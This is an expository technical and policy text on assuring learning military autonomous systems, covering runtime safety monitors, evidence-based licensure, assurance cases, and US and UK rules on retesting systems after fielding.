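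A monitor depends on its sensors. Suppose the aircraft in the dive switches to its backup at an indicated 200 metres, which should leave 25 metres to spare, but the altimeter reads 60 metres too high, so the true height is 140 metres. Even though the backup works as designed, the aircraft hits the ground while descending at 53 metres per second. If the altimeter reads too low, as Watchkeeper's laser altimeters did in cloud, the backup takes over unnecessarily.

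The monitor can compare several sensors that fail for different reasons, such as a radio altimeter and a satellite position checked against a terrain map. If they disagree, it still needs a rule for choosing which reading to use. An enemy who falsifies satellite signals can shift an aircraft's apparent position by a few kilometres, causing a correctly implemented monitor to keep the aircraft inside the wrong area.

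The backup can also be wrong for the situation. Pulling up keeps an aircraft from hitting the ground, but it could cause a collision with another aircraft directly above. The Navy's idling boats posed a similar problem for nearby traffic. NASA built the F-15's network because a conventional controller copes less well with damage, but the backup was the conventional controller. If the network failed on a damaged aircraft, the switch would return the pilot to the controller that the network was supposed to improve on.

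Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two kinds of backup by their purpose. A recovery backup only removes the danger, for instance by turning a satellite's solar panels towards the Sun and waiting for instructions. A reversionary backup can finish the mission with simpler software. The reversionary backup disrupts the mission less, but engineers have more to verify.

### Interventions that nobody needed

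A backup that takes over needlessly can make a mission fail even if the aircraft lands safely. In *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020) note that recovery controllers are designed to be safe but will very likely disrupt what the system was doing. They propose using machine learning to find a switching rule that balances safety against disruption. This may produce a better rule, but engineers would then have to verify a learned component in the part of the system that was supposed to be simple. If they retrained it after each update, the protection would no longer be fixed.

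Frequent interruptions also tempt people to turn the protection off, as the Watchkeeper crew did after two aborted landings.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a satellite test that shows how difficult it is to recognise a needless intervention. A neural network trained on the ground had to point a small satellite's sensor within 30 degrees of a target while keeping it at least 45 degrees from the Sun. A separate program, called a watchdog, analysed activity inside the network to predict whether it would meet both requirements. The predicted performance began to fall about 900 seconds into the test, nearly six minutes before the satellite stopped meeting the pointing requirement at about 1,250 seconds. However, the network had correctly turned the sensor away from the target to avoid the Sun. A rule that switched to a backup whenever predicted performance fell could have interrupted this manoeuvre.

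This was one scenario, and the paper leaves the full results for the satellite's safety limits to later work. The satellite's network did not learn in orbit. Hobbs and colleagues expect that onboard learning, if it becomes practical, will mean less opportunity for testing and greater reliance on watchdogs and safety limits, but they do not yet offer a way to verify such learning.

### Avoiding the ground and identifying the target

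A rule is much better suited to a monitor if sensors can measure what it governs, a violation can be predicted from physics a few seconds ahead, and the backup is nearly always safe.

| Rule | What the monitor needs | Backup |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stay above the ground | Height, descent rate and a terrain map | Pull up |
| Stay inside an area | Position, speed and a boundary | Turn back |
| Avoid another aircraft | Its position and its likely movements | Turn away |
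| Attack only the right target | What the object is, and whether attacking it is lawful | Hold fire |

The third rule is harder because the other aircraft can move unexpectedly. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) analysed a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network would rejoin a formation under runtime assurance. The analysis required the system to keep the flight safe for "reasonable" movements of the lead aircraft in scenarios planned beforehand, but an enemy pilot has no reason to follow such a plan.

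The fourth rule fails on all three counts. No sensor measures whether a vehicle is hostile. The monitor has to infer it from images, signals and context, the same task the main software may have got wrong. If engineers had a monitor that always identified targets correctly, they would use it as the main software. A wrong identification may also cause no abnormal movement before launch, so there may be no warning sign comparable to a falling altitude. And holding fire is unsafe when the object is an incoming missile, as Patriot crews knew in 2003.

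Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, suggest making the recognition step easier to check. Software that recognises a pedestrian would also report its evidence, its uncertainty and the conditions in which its answer should hold. If those conditions did not apply, it would report "unknown", and a monitor could react. The paper sets out a research agenda and does not test the approach on a vehicle. The approach also misses cases where the software is confident, the conditions seem normal and the answer is wrong, as with a good decoy.

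A second recognition program could still catch some errors. Suppose the main software proposes 1,000 attacks, of which 20 are against the wrong target. A monitor that detects 80% of the errors and wrongly rejects 5% of the correct proposals would stop 16 of the 20 mistaken attacks and 49 of the 980 correct ones. About three-quarters of its interventions would be needless, and four mistaken attacks would go ahead. If both programs had been trained on the same images, they would tend to make the same mistakes, and the monitor would detect fewer than 80% of the errors.

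Engineers can also have a monitor check conditions that it can verify without identifying the target. It can block a launch outside a permitted area, after a set time or without an operator's approval. In 2003, a no-fire corridor along the Tornado's approach to its base might have saved the crew without anyone having to identify the aircraft. The corridor would also have stopped Patriot from firing at an Iraqi missile flying through it.

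## Evidence-based licensure and assurance cases kept up to date

A monitor can keep an aircraft above the ground, but it cannot reliably detect whether the aircraft has chosen the right target. For such decisions, the people who field the system must either find other grounds for trusting it or keep it out of situations where they have none. Evidence-based licensure is meant to help them do both. An authority permits a system to carry out named missions in named conditions, then widens or withdraws the permission as evidence accumulates.

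Tate, Grier and colleagues set out the idea of evidence-based licensure in *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (2016), an Institute for Defense Analyses study for the Air Force Research Laboratory.

### Why a final test is not enough

Tate and colleagues argued that traditional development tests and operational trials will generally not show that an autonomous system is safe and effective. They cited four difficulties identified by a Pentagon working group. There are too many possible situations to test, surroundings are unpredictable, parts that behave well separately can behave unexpectedly together, and people and machines can misinterpret each other. All four are worse when a system learns, because its response to the same input can change over time. They wrote that testing such a system may, in practice, never end.

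An ordinary aircraft has to carry out commands faithfully, but an autonomous one also has to generate sensible commands. *Acquisition Challenges of Autonomous Systems* (Tate and Sparrow, 2018) contrasts testing the software that makes these decisions with testing a car tyre. Engineers understand the physics of tyres well enough to estimate a tyre's grip at 15 degrees from its grip at 10 and 20. They have no comparable theory for decision software, which may work in two tested conditions and fail in one between them.

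Autonomy also creates requirements that equipment never had to meet. As Tate and Sparrow point out, a rifle's safety certificate covers the risk that the rifle explodes in the user's face, but not the risk that the soldier shoots a civilian, which the army relies on selection and training to prevent. If a machine decides when to shoot, its designers have to prevent it from shooting civilians and produce evidence that they have done so.

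### Claim, evidence and argument

The proposal builds on the dependability case (a claim, the evidence for it and the argument that connects them), which a US National Research Council committee recommended for critical software in 2007. In a companion volume of technical appendices, Tate, Grier and colleagues (2016) quote the committee's definition of a dependable system as one that produces the consequences it was designed to produce "and no adverse effects, in its intended environment". A dependability case therefore concerns a particular environment.

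Large claims rest on smaller ones. For example, the claim that a drone will not crash into obstacles might depend on its ability to detect buildings in flight. An illustrative case for one of the smaller claims could look like this:

1. Claim: in daylight and light wind, the drone does not hit masts.
2. Evidence: in 2,000 recorded approaches, it detected every mast from at least 200 metres away. Flight tests show that it needs 80 metres to turn aside.
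3. Argument: the drone detects masts well before it has to turn, so it has room to avoid them.

A written argument helps reviewers see which part to check again after an update, which they could not tell from a certificate marked "passed". If new software doubles the drone's speed but its maximum sideways acceleration stays the same, it needs about four times the distance to turn, or 320 metres. The detection results may still be valid, but they no longer support the claim.

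The companion volume describes four kinds of evidence. The first is evidence from design, which proofs and other formal methods provide. The second is a long record of steady improvement, which counts for more than one good final result. The third is successful repair, because a fix that removes a fault without causing new ones suggests that the engineers understand their system. By this standard, the partial fix to Patriot's clock that Skeel described would have been evidence against the system. The fourth is good behaviour outside the tested conditions, which is especially relevant to a system that has to cope with surprises.

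### A licence for light wind and flat ground

Tate and colleagues compare a licence for an autonomous military system to a driving licence, which lets a person drive a car on public roads but not a bus or a motorcycle. The driver has provided enough evidence for that purpose, but not proof beyond all doubt. A military licence would specify the permitted missions, environments and way of operating the system, and would often cover a team of people and machines.

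The main example is a reconnaissance drone that plans its own route to a target. Strong wind pushes it off its path and causes errors in its speed estimate, which is dangerous near trees, buildings and utility poles. The first licence would therefore cover light wind over flat ground. Separate licences would then allow stronger wind or obstacles, but not both, and a licence for general operations would come last.

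A drone that flies safely in wind and safely among obstacles may still crash when it faces both at once. Suppose the drone passes poles at a distance of 10 metres and drifts up to 2 metres in light wind and 12 metres in strong wind. It could fly safely among poles in light wind and over open fields in strong wind, yet hit a pole when flying among them in strong wind.

Each combination therefore needs its own evidence. To support a claim of at most one crash in 1,000 hours, testers need about 3,000 hours without a crash. The four combinations of wind and terrain would take 12,000 hours if no results carried over from one to another. Adding night, snow and jamming would raise the number of combinations to 32 and the testing time to 96,000 hours. A force would probably license only the combinations it needs most, unless engineers could show why results from one apply to another.

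A system can still be worth fielding under a restricted licence. Tate and colleagues describe a drone that engineers eventually want to fly day and night in all weather. It enters service only for daytime imaging in fair weather and light wind, and its operational flights then provide evidence for a wider licence. A licence that excluded landings in low cloud would have ruled out the approach on which Watchkeeper WK006 crashed.

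Such limits are harder to apply to conditions that an enemy controls. A crew can check the wind before take-off, but jamming may start halfway through the flight. A licence limited to flights without jamming would have to specify what the drone should do if jamming starts.

The companion volume also describes how Maryland licenses teenagers. For the first 151 days, a new driver may not carry passengers under 18 from outside the family without a qualified supervising driver. The provisional period lasts 18 months and starts again after an accident or an offence. According to the volume, this system came from observing many teenage drivers over a long time, and no comparable record exists for most autonomous systems. An examiner can also assume that a teenager who drives well for half an hour knows what a tree is, but would need evidence to assume the same of software.

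### An answer key, a grader and a score

To address the oracle problem, Tate and colleagues propose building a large set of "normative oracles", which tell good behaviour from bad. Each has a standard of desirable behaviour, a method for comparing actual behaviour with the standard, and a way of expressing the result. They liken these to an answer key, a grader and a score. For a patrol drone, the standard could be to stay within 30 metres of the planned route. A program would compare the drone's position with the route every second, and the score would be the share of the flight spent within the limit.

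Engineers can define an oracle without knowing the best decision in advance. Recognising that a vehicle is stuck is easy, even though choosing a good path through rough ground is difficult. Some oracles can be programs, while others depend on expert judgement. According to the companion volume, the hardest oracles to write concern behaviour between the technical details and the final outcome. Engineers can easily check a circuit's voltage or whether a driverless car had an accident, but it is harder to define when the car hesitates too long at a junction.

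The oracle, the standard used to judge whether a test result is correct, can also be wrong. For example, the landing logic behind the WK006 crash would have passed a test whose oracle was based on Watchkeeper's functional specification.

Tate and colleagues also warn about moving an oracle into the system it was checking. Their example is a fault in the Boeing 787's transponder, which broadcasts data about the aircraft. An oracle checked whether the boundaries of the data packets were aligned. Developers built this check into a routine that handled misaligned packets, but they set no standard for the routine and did not monitor it during testing. They therefore did not know how often packets were misaligned or how long the system took to recover.

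A repair routine can hide a serious problem in this way. For illustration, if it corrected ten misalignments a minute and each correction took two seconds, every misalignment would eventually be corrected, but the transponder would spend a third of its time recovering. The same applies to any runtime monitor that becomes part of an aircraft.

### Why the vehicle hit the tree

Tate wants testers to measure a system's reasoning as well as its performance. He distinguishes five reasons why a vehicle that is supposed to avoid trees might hit one. The remedies in the table are examples.

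| What happened inside the vehicle | Possible remedy |
| --- | --- |
| It did not see the tree | A better or cleaner camera |
| It saw something but did not recognise a tree | More varied training images |
| It recognised a tree but did not understand that trees block the way | A corrected model of obstacles |
| It understood this but planned a bad path | A change to the path planner |
| It chose to hit the tree to avoid something worse | Perhaps none |

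All five causes look the same from outside, and engineers who guess wrong may spend a month collecting pictures of trees when the path planner was at fault. Knowing why the vehicle acted as it did also matters when it succeeds, because Tate wants certifiers to be able to trust it in untested situations on the grounds that it consistently acts for the right reasons.

*The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems* (Haugh, Sparrow and Tate, 2018) describes image-analysis systems that gave correct answers for the wrong reason. They learned to tell American from Russian military equipment by whether the picture was brightly lit. Such a system could score perfectly on a test set with the same lighting pattern and still fail on pictures taken on a cloudy day.

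Reasoning is much harder to measure in learned components than in a conventional program, whose steps an engineer can follow. Haugh and colleagues compare a neural network's output to a hunch, produced by a large number of weighted sums that mean little to a reader. A full record of the network's internal state would be too complex to understand, and a small sample might leave out what mattered. They also caution that even if a system explained its own behaviour, engineers would still have to look inside it to verify that the explanation was true.

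Taking such measurements is also difficult in practice. Tate and Sparrow expect that vendors may see it as an attempt to acquire their trade secrets. On a small drone, measuring equipment uses some of the limited space, weight and power, and it can distort the behaviour that engineers want to observe.

Engineers can partly check why a system acts as it does without understanding individual weights. If the vehicle has separate programs for recognising objects and planning a path, they can give the planner a perfect map of the trees. If the vehicle still hits one, the recognition program is not the only problem. They can also darken the pictures of tanks and see whether the answers change. These tests are less useful when a single network turns camera images directly into steering commands, because there is no map to replace. They also find only the wrong reasons that somebody thinks to test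 for. For such a network, "acting for the right reasons" remains a weak basis for extending a licence to new conditions.

### Relicensing after fielding

Tate and colleagues want the evidence to keep flowing after fielding. Test results would inform the licences of systems already in service, and operational data would inform the licences of new ones. Several events could lead to a new review:

- A scheduled date arrives, as with the periodic recertification of a system that learns.
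- Engineers release an upgrade or add a feature.
- The requirements change, which may invalidate the arguments behind existing licences.
- A runtime monitor finds a growing mismatch between the system's decisions and a normative oracle, which triggers a "recall" of that unit.

The review includes repeat tests to check that the system is still dependable, and the licence may then be widened, narrowed or otherwise changed. If learning has made the system less dependable, engineers may be able to reset it to its original state. However, if the system had learned to cope with an enemy tactic that the original version could not handle, resetting it would remove that ability.

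An example in the companion volume shows why even sensible learning may need a review. An autonomous aircraft overheats its brakes on landing and learns to brake more gently and use more runway. This solves the problem at a large airfield, but if commanders then sent the aircraft to a short strip it was already licensed to use, it might run off the end. The licence would need to limit how far learning could lengthen the landing, or the change would have to trigger a review before the next flight to a short strip.

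Slow changes are easy to miss. Suppose a vehicle passes obstacles at 10 metres and learning reduces the distance by 1% a week. A monitor that compares each week with the last would detect a change of at most 10 centimetres, but after a year the distance would be 5.9 metres (10 × 0.99⁵²). The monitor therefore needs to compare the distance with a fixed standard. The companion volume adds that an opponent could deliberately teach a system bad habits when little is at stake and exploit them later.

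If each unit learns separately, each needs its own review. Testing each of 100 drones for one day every quarter takes 400 test days a year. Haugh and colleagues add that testers will have to predict what a learning system might become, as well as assess what it is today. Without such predictions, nobody can be sure that a licence will remain valid until the next review.

The 2016 paper proposes these arrangements but does not demonstrate them on a fielded system. It concludes that testing methods at the time were insufficient to support fielding autonomous systems that learn.

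### An assurance case for a nuclear inspection robot

An assurance case written as a fixed document can go out of date with the next update. Engineers or software revise a dynamic assurance case as evidence changes. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this before deployment, during operation and after modifications. Its example is a model of a wheeled robot that patrols a nuclear store and measures radiation at four points.

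A safety controller allows the robot full speed at low radiation, slows it above one threshold and stops it above a higher one. The researchers described this controller in a formal language and checked it with a model checker, a program that searches all the states a model can reach. The model had 209 states, and the search confirmed that the controller could not get stuck and always behaved predictably. They used a second model checker, PRISM, to calculate probabilities, such as the chance that the robot enters a forbidden zone.

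They then wrote a program that updates the assurance case when an engineer saves changes to the list of properties PRISM checks. The program reruns the checks, reads the results and rebuilds the argument as a diagram with a main claim and a smaller claim for each property. The engineer does not have to copy results by hand, which removes one source of mistakes.

| Part of the framework | Status in 2025 |
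| --- | --- |
| Model checks before deployment | Demonstrated on the model |
| Rebuilding the argument from PRISM results | Demonstrated |
| Linking the other model checker's results to the argument | Done by hand |
| Monitors that reopen a claim during operation | Proposed |
| Identifying which claims an update affects | Proposed |
| Learned components | Future work |

In the proposed operating phase, a monitor would reopen a claim if its assumptions failed or confidence in it fell below a stated level, such as 95%. After an update, software would classify each claim as valid, invalid or uncertain. Computers would rerun the proofs that take little effort to repeat, and people would review claims that are safety-critical or take a lot of effort to recheck.

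The demonstrated part is useful but covers the easier half of the problem, because the robot follows a fixed route, faces no enemy and does not learn. Model checking also cannot show whether the rules are right. At the highest radiation level, the robot stops and waits for recovery. A proof can confirm that it always stops, but people have to judge whether it should stop where fetching it is dangerous.

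### Licensed parts may not fit together

Relicensing would be much quicker if engineers could license components separately and combine the results, but changing one component can break an assumption in another's licence. The companion volume gives a hypothetical example of an autonomous truck in which one program must detect stop signs from 50 metres away and another needs the detection by 40 metres to work out where the sign is. If an update made the first program faster but cut its range to 35 metres, the second would receive detections later than its licence assumes, even though nobody had changed it.

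Engineers can check for such mismatches if they have written down every input and output, but they may still leave something out. The companion volume describes a delivery drone with one licensed program for finding its position and another for planning paths around trees and wires, but neither licence covers a car coming along the road.

Doubts about individual claims also add up. Suppose a licence rests on 20 claims, all of which have to be true, and reviewers are 95% confident in each. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all 20 are true is only 36% (0.95²⁰). To be at least 95% confident that all 20 are true, whether or not the doubts are independent, reviewers need 99.75% confidence in each. Tate and colleagues acknowledged that they had no strong theory of how to combine evidence and listed the problem as a subject for research.

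### A case can persuade and still be wrong

The people who write a dependability case usually want the system to pass. They can choose favourable evidence or omit an awkward result. Hawley reported that the Army's request to release new Patriot software after the 2006 test mostly left out the crews' difficulties.

A case can also mislead without any such intention. In the nuclear robot's list of properties, one claim is that warning-level radiation always makes the robot enter its slower Caution mode. The formula listed for it is

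P ≥ 1 [F (rad = 1 & sw = 1)]

Here rad = 1 means warning-level radiation, sw = 1 means Caution mode, and F means "at some point". The formula therefore requires only that the robot is certain to be in Caution mode during warning-level radiation at least once. A robot that did not respond to the first warning but slowed down at the second would satisfy it. The claim requires a formula that covers every warning. Software that rebuilds the argument automatically would repeat this mismatch each time.

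Tate and Sparrow suggest a remedy inspired by the philosopher Karl Popper's view that scientists should test theories by trying to refute them. They propose that people consider a system dependable to the extent that they have tried as hard as possible to prove otherwise and failed. A separate team could try to break the assurance case, and Haugh and colleagues describe how software could help by learning which simulated conditions make the system fail.

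This gives reviewers a better reason for confidence than a list of successes, but its value depends on how skilled the attackers are and how long they try. Tate and Sparrow concede that nobody yet knows in general how much testing is enough. Reviewers also have to decide which failures matter. Haugh and colleagues would accept a weakness that appears only in heavy rain below −40 °C, since those conditions do not occur together. In war, however, an enemy may deliberately create strange conditions that a developer might be tempted to dismiss as impossible.

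### Speed and independence

After each design change, the system must be licensed again, which takes additional work. According to a survey cited by Abeywickrama and colleagues, engineers still maintain safety cases largely by hand, which is expensive and error-prone, and they tend to overestimate how much of a case a change affects.

If engineers release software every week and a review takes 10 days, the fleet will always run software that is between 10 and 17 days old, even if reviewers can work on several versions at once. That may be acceptable for a supply vehicle in peacetime, but in Ukraine the enemy may have changed its jamming before a drone gets the update. As a compromise, a narrow licence could let the new version start with low-risk missions while evidence for the others accumulates, although this does not help if the riskier missions are the ones that need the update.

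It is also unclear who should grant the licence. A military service that urgently needs a drone may judge the evidence generously, and the manufacturer has a financial interest in approval. Tate notes that existing defence bodies for weapon, laser and software safety already act much like certifiers. He considers their separation from development a problem and wants to remove the divisions between engineering, development tests, operational tests and later reassessment.

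Closer involvement would give reviewers better access to the evidence, but it could make them less independent. Reviewers who helped choose the tests may be reluctant to conclude that those tests were inadequate. Testers could work alongside the developers while a separate authority, with its own specialists and a right to see the software, decides on the licence. Access is not guaranteed, as the restrictions on the Watchkeeper accident panel showed.

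### Is this only V&V continued through life?

Much of the evidence supports the sceptical view that licensure is a new name for verification and validation (V&V) that continues after fielding. Tate and colleagues call their proposal a framework for test, evaluation, verification and validation, and Tate describes it as an extension of existing work on safety and cybersecurity. The 2004 taxonomy already treated maintenance as a development process, so checking a new version before release is ordinary V&V. Proofs, tests and oracles are also methods of verification or validation whether engineers use them before or after fielding.

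The proposal goes beyond checking because people use the results to decide where a system may operate. In the supply vehicle example, time in rubble raised the overall failure rate to about one per 20,000 hours. A licence restricted to roads would lower it to one per 100,000 hours without any change to the software, but the army would have to find another way to supply units in the rubble. Runtime assurance also goes beyond checking, because it acts on the system during operation.

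A licence also gives someone the authority to stop or restrict the system, which an unfavourable test report may not. Officials relied on advice after the first Watchkeeper crash, but a licensing authority could have barred the master override until engineers had corrected the landing logic. The authority would have had to understand the danger and accept more aborted landings, and the Army would have had to obey the restriction when the weather worsened.

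## American and British rules on systems that change after fielding

Neither the United States nor Britain has rules that give a licensing authority the power to restrict a weapon, but both have rules on testing autonomous or AI-based military systems. Three texts deal with changes after fielding. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) binds the American armed forces when they develop and use autonomous weapons. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives guidance to American testers. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) sets rules for AI throughout British defence.

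### The versions in force in December 2026

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, ordering another update within 90 days and annual reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The update was still pending on 24 July, when Tan (2026) argued for tighter definitions in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no replacement appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 version is probably still in force.

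The guidebook dates from September 2025. The public version of JSP 936 dates from November 2024. The ministry must review it at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026. No newer version appears to be public. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that the ministry's Defence AI Centre published a handbook in 2026 to help developers follow JSP 936, so the policy was still in use that year.

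### What the American directive requires after a change

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Both must undergo rigorous V&V and realistic testing against an adaptive enemy. The directive excludes unarmed platforms, so it would not cover an American equivalent of Watchkeeper or an uncrewed supply vehicle, although either could kill someone in a crash.

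The directive allows for some failures, as does the second definition of dependability from 2004. Minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission, so a weapon that never fires would not meet this standard. The directive gives no figure for an acceptable level. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

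After a weapon's initial operational tests, any change must go through "appropriate" V&V and testing to ensure it has not degraded critical safety features. Testers also have to identify new operating states, such as a new mode between tracking a target and firing at it. The Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation, who oversees realistic trials, can order separate tests of each new or revised state. If a change affects which states can follow which, the whole system may need another operational test.

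These detailed triggers suit conventional software. A weapon with four states has at most 12 moves between them (4 × 3), and a fifth state raises the maximum to 20, so testers can list what is new. When engineers retrain a neural network, the states and moves may stay the same while the weapon's response to a particular truck changes. The general duty to test still applies, but a list of states would not help testers find that change.

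Some changes also need approval from senior Pentagon officials. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. A modified weapon needs a new senior review only if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved. Each version is compared with the approved weapon rather than the previous version, so a series of small updates should eventually trigger a review. The directive does not define "substantially". The service that owns the weapon submits it for review, so in practice that service first judges whether the changes are substantial, with advice from a working group if it asks.

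Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review. So are weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided that an operator supervises them and they target equipment rather than people. Patriot's automatic mode appears to qualify when it protects a base. An update to its classification software would therefore need testing but no senior approval, even though misclassification contributed to the deaths in 2003. If the military need is urgent, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for other weapons, but not the required testing.

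The services must also monitor for changes in design or in the operational environment that call for more testing. The use of Patriot against Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War would have called for new tests under this rule, even without any change in software. For weapons that go through senior review, the services must also monitor changes in data inputs and use. Keeping Patriot launchers on standby in automatic mode was a change in use, but the exemption would probably have excluded Patriot from this stricter monitoring.

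The Department of Defense also treats fast modification as a protection. Before senior officials approve a weapon for fielding, tests must demonstrate that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. This is a maintainability requirement, but it sets no time limit, so the 15 days that Patriot's clock correction took to reach Dhahran might have seemed fast enough in advance.

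### The Pentagon's testing guidebook

The guidebook states that it "is not a directive", and it assigns no responsibilities. It offers methods to government test teams and covers a system's whole life, from early simulation to tests during operation and upkeep. A tester who wants to re-examine a fielded vehicle can cite it in support, but a commander who refuses would not be violating it.

The guidebook treats dynamic learning as a separate challenge from changing missions and "black box" components, whose inner workings testers cannot see. The separation is useful because the three have different causes. A mission can change while the software stays the same, and a network can be opaque even if it learns nothing after fielding. The guidebook warns that black-box components lead to unknown performance in untested scenarios. Learning adds to this problem because it can also make results from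 tested scenarios out of date.

The guidebook includes post-acceptance testing in the test strategy, together with adversarial testing and formal verification. Planners should therefore consider post-acceptance tests from the start, when they can still reserve money, test ranges and instruments for them. The guidebook places task-based certification under the analysis of test data, along with the quantification of risk. The certificate is for a task, much like the licences for named missions that Tate and colleagues proposed.

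Suppose a vehicle had separate certificates for following a road, recognising other vehicles and stopping for people. New software for recognising vehicles would put the second certificate in doubt, and perhaps the third if both tasks used the same network, but the first might remain valid. If a single certificate covered the whole vehicle, testers would have to repeat every test or guess which ones they could skip.

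The guidebook also recommends runtime assurance, assurance cases, continuous testing and instruments that record a system's reasoning. American testers therefore have official support for most of the methods researchers have proposed for systems that change after fielding, but they are not required to use them.

### How JSP 936 defines dependability

According to JSP 936, dependability concerns how much a user can rely on the "safe, secure and correct operation" of a system in a given context. The UK Ministry of Defence provides no scale for measuring it. People's confidence in the system must match the reliance they place on it, and the risk owner, who answers for the risk, must judge whether the evidence is adequate throughout the system's life.

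| Term | 2004 taxonomy | JSP 936 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dependability | Ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted | How much the user can rely on safe, secure and correct operation in context |
| Availability | Readiness for correct service | Named only as a security concept |
| Reliability | Continuity of correct service | Correct operation within acceptable limits; the wider principle adds robustness and security |
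| Safety | Absence of catastrophic consequences | Freedom from unacceptable or intolerable harm |
| Integrity | Absence of improper alterations | Named as a security concept, with separate rules on the origin of data |
| Maintainability | Ability to undergo modifications and repairs | Ease of fixing errors and updating software as the environment changes |

The 2004 taxonomy and JSP 936 differ most on whether reliability always requires continuous running. Suppose a drone's recognition software is right 99% of the time but shuts down every five hours. Under the taxonomy, its reliability is poor because correct service keeps stopping. Under JSP 936, engineers could call the software reliable if its answers met the performance target, unless there was also a target for continuous running. JSP 936 also makes security part of dependability, whereas the taxonomy treats it as a related but separate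 concept.

The British definition gives less weight to the reasons behind a system's decisions than Tate does. The ministry accepts that a learned model's individual decisions may be impossible to explain, and it relies on testing to establish the overall level of risk. This is practical for neural networks, but it provides weaker grounds for trusting them in untested conditions. JSP 936 prohibits the use of AI in any application for which developers cannot produce adequate assurance.

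### Who is responsible in Britain

JSP 936 makes people besides the operator responsible for every AI system. Those in charge must name someone responsible for each factor that affects the outcome, such as the correctness of the training data. Each major organisation in the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and its executive board must send the second permanent under secretary, a senior civil servant, an annual statement of ethical assurance backed by evidence.

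The level of approval depends on a project's ethical risk rating. An organisation can approve minor and moderate risks itself, while major risks go to a body that oversees all of defence. The second permanent under secretary decides on severe and critical risks, or ministers do in exceptional cases. The rating covers the risk that remains when safeguards work as intended. If a team overestimates how well its runtime monitor works, a severe risk may receive a moderate rating, and the organisation that wants the system can approve it.

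If a system behaves outside acceptable bounds, operators must take it out of service until someone at the right level has reviewed it. This duty is stronger than the advice that followed the first Watchkeeper crash, but it depends on somebody recognising that the behaviour is unacceptable.

### A recognition model retrained on a month of field data

Suppose a vehicle patrols a border road and uses a neural network to recognise other vehicles. The enemy has begun to hide trucks under a new kind of netting, so engineers retrain the network on a month of footage from the patrols. The share of hidden trucks it recognises rises from 60% to 90%, but the share of ambulances it mistakes for military trucks rises from 1% to 7%. Engineers use the term "catastrophic forgetting" for a severe loss of earlier abilities during retraining.

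In the United States, the rules depend on what the vehicle can do with the result. If it is unarmed, the directive does not apply, though other safety and acquisition rules may. If it is armed and an operator selects every target, the new network needs testing but no senior review. If the vehicle selects its own targets, the service also has to decide whether the change is substantial. Retraining the network to recognise the same trucks under new netting might not seem substantial, but the netting is arguably a new enemy countermeasure. The case for a senior review would be clearer if the engineers had added a new type of target.

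JSP 936 applies whether or not the vehicle is armed. Before the retrained network is used, the risk owner has to know enough about its assumptions, known errors and intended conditions to understand the risk. If the change affects the overall risk, the team must repeat the ethical assessment, and the new rating determines who approves. Users must take part in testing after retraining. This requirement addresses a weakness Hawley found in Patriot, where the Army had assumed crews would compensate for known errors.

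Testers must check both old and new behaviour, including cases at the edge of the approved conditions and safe responses outside them. Rechecking old behaviour is called regression testing, and it could reveal the problem with ambulances if the test set contained enough of them. With 10 independent pictures of ambulances, the chance that the network makes no mistake is

0.93¹⁰ = 0.48

A regression test on 50 pictures of ambulances has about a 0.03 chance of missing the fault. JSP 936 calls for evidence that the testing was sufficient but does not set a minimum number of pictures. A team could test on 10 pictures and have an almost even chance of missing the fault.

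The ministry also requires separate data sets for training, development tests and independent verification, and a record of where all the data came from. The verification data should come from a separate collection where possible. These rules would help engineers find and remove footage from an unreliable source, but would not reveal labelling mistakes common to all three sets.

| Question | Directive 3000.09 | 2025 guidebook | JSP 936 |
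| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does it apply to this vehicle? | Only if it is armed | Yes, as advice | Yes |
| Who approves the new network? | Senior officials if the vehicle selects its own targets, the change is substantial and no exemption or waiver applies | Nobody | The risk owner must accept the risk, and the rating may require higher approval |
| What needs retesting? | Critical safety features and, if ordered, new or revised operating states | It recommends methods | Existing and new behaviour, across and beyond the approved conditions |
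| What follows release? | Monitoring for changes that need more tests | Advice on post-acceptance testing | Monitoring of performance and environment at an appropriate rate |
| What is left open? | What counts as substantial, and who approves smaller changes | Whether anyone has to follow it | How many tests are enough, and how often to monitor |

None of the three texts sets a failure rate that the retrained network has to meet. Neither the directive nor JSP 936 explicitly requires the unit to keep the old network ready in case the new one fails. For this patrol, going back to the old network would restore the better recognition of ambulances but lose the ability to find hidden trucks. A commander might therefore want to choose between the networks by area, since the old one would be better near a hospital.

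The gap is larger if the vehicle retrains itself during patrols. The directive has no separate rule for this. If testers treated every adjustment as a change to the system, they could not keep up with a network like the one in NASA's F-15, which adjusted its weights 80 times a second. They could test limits on what the network may learn, but it is unclear from the directive whether that would be enough. JSP 936 at least recommends that plans cover how developers will control and assure online learning, and it requires procedures for any AI that people intend to modify. When people and AI learn from each other, developers must assure each team separately. This rule is sensible because the F-15's network learned different things from its two pilots.

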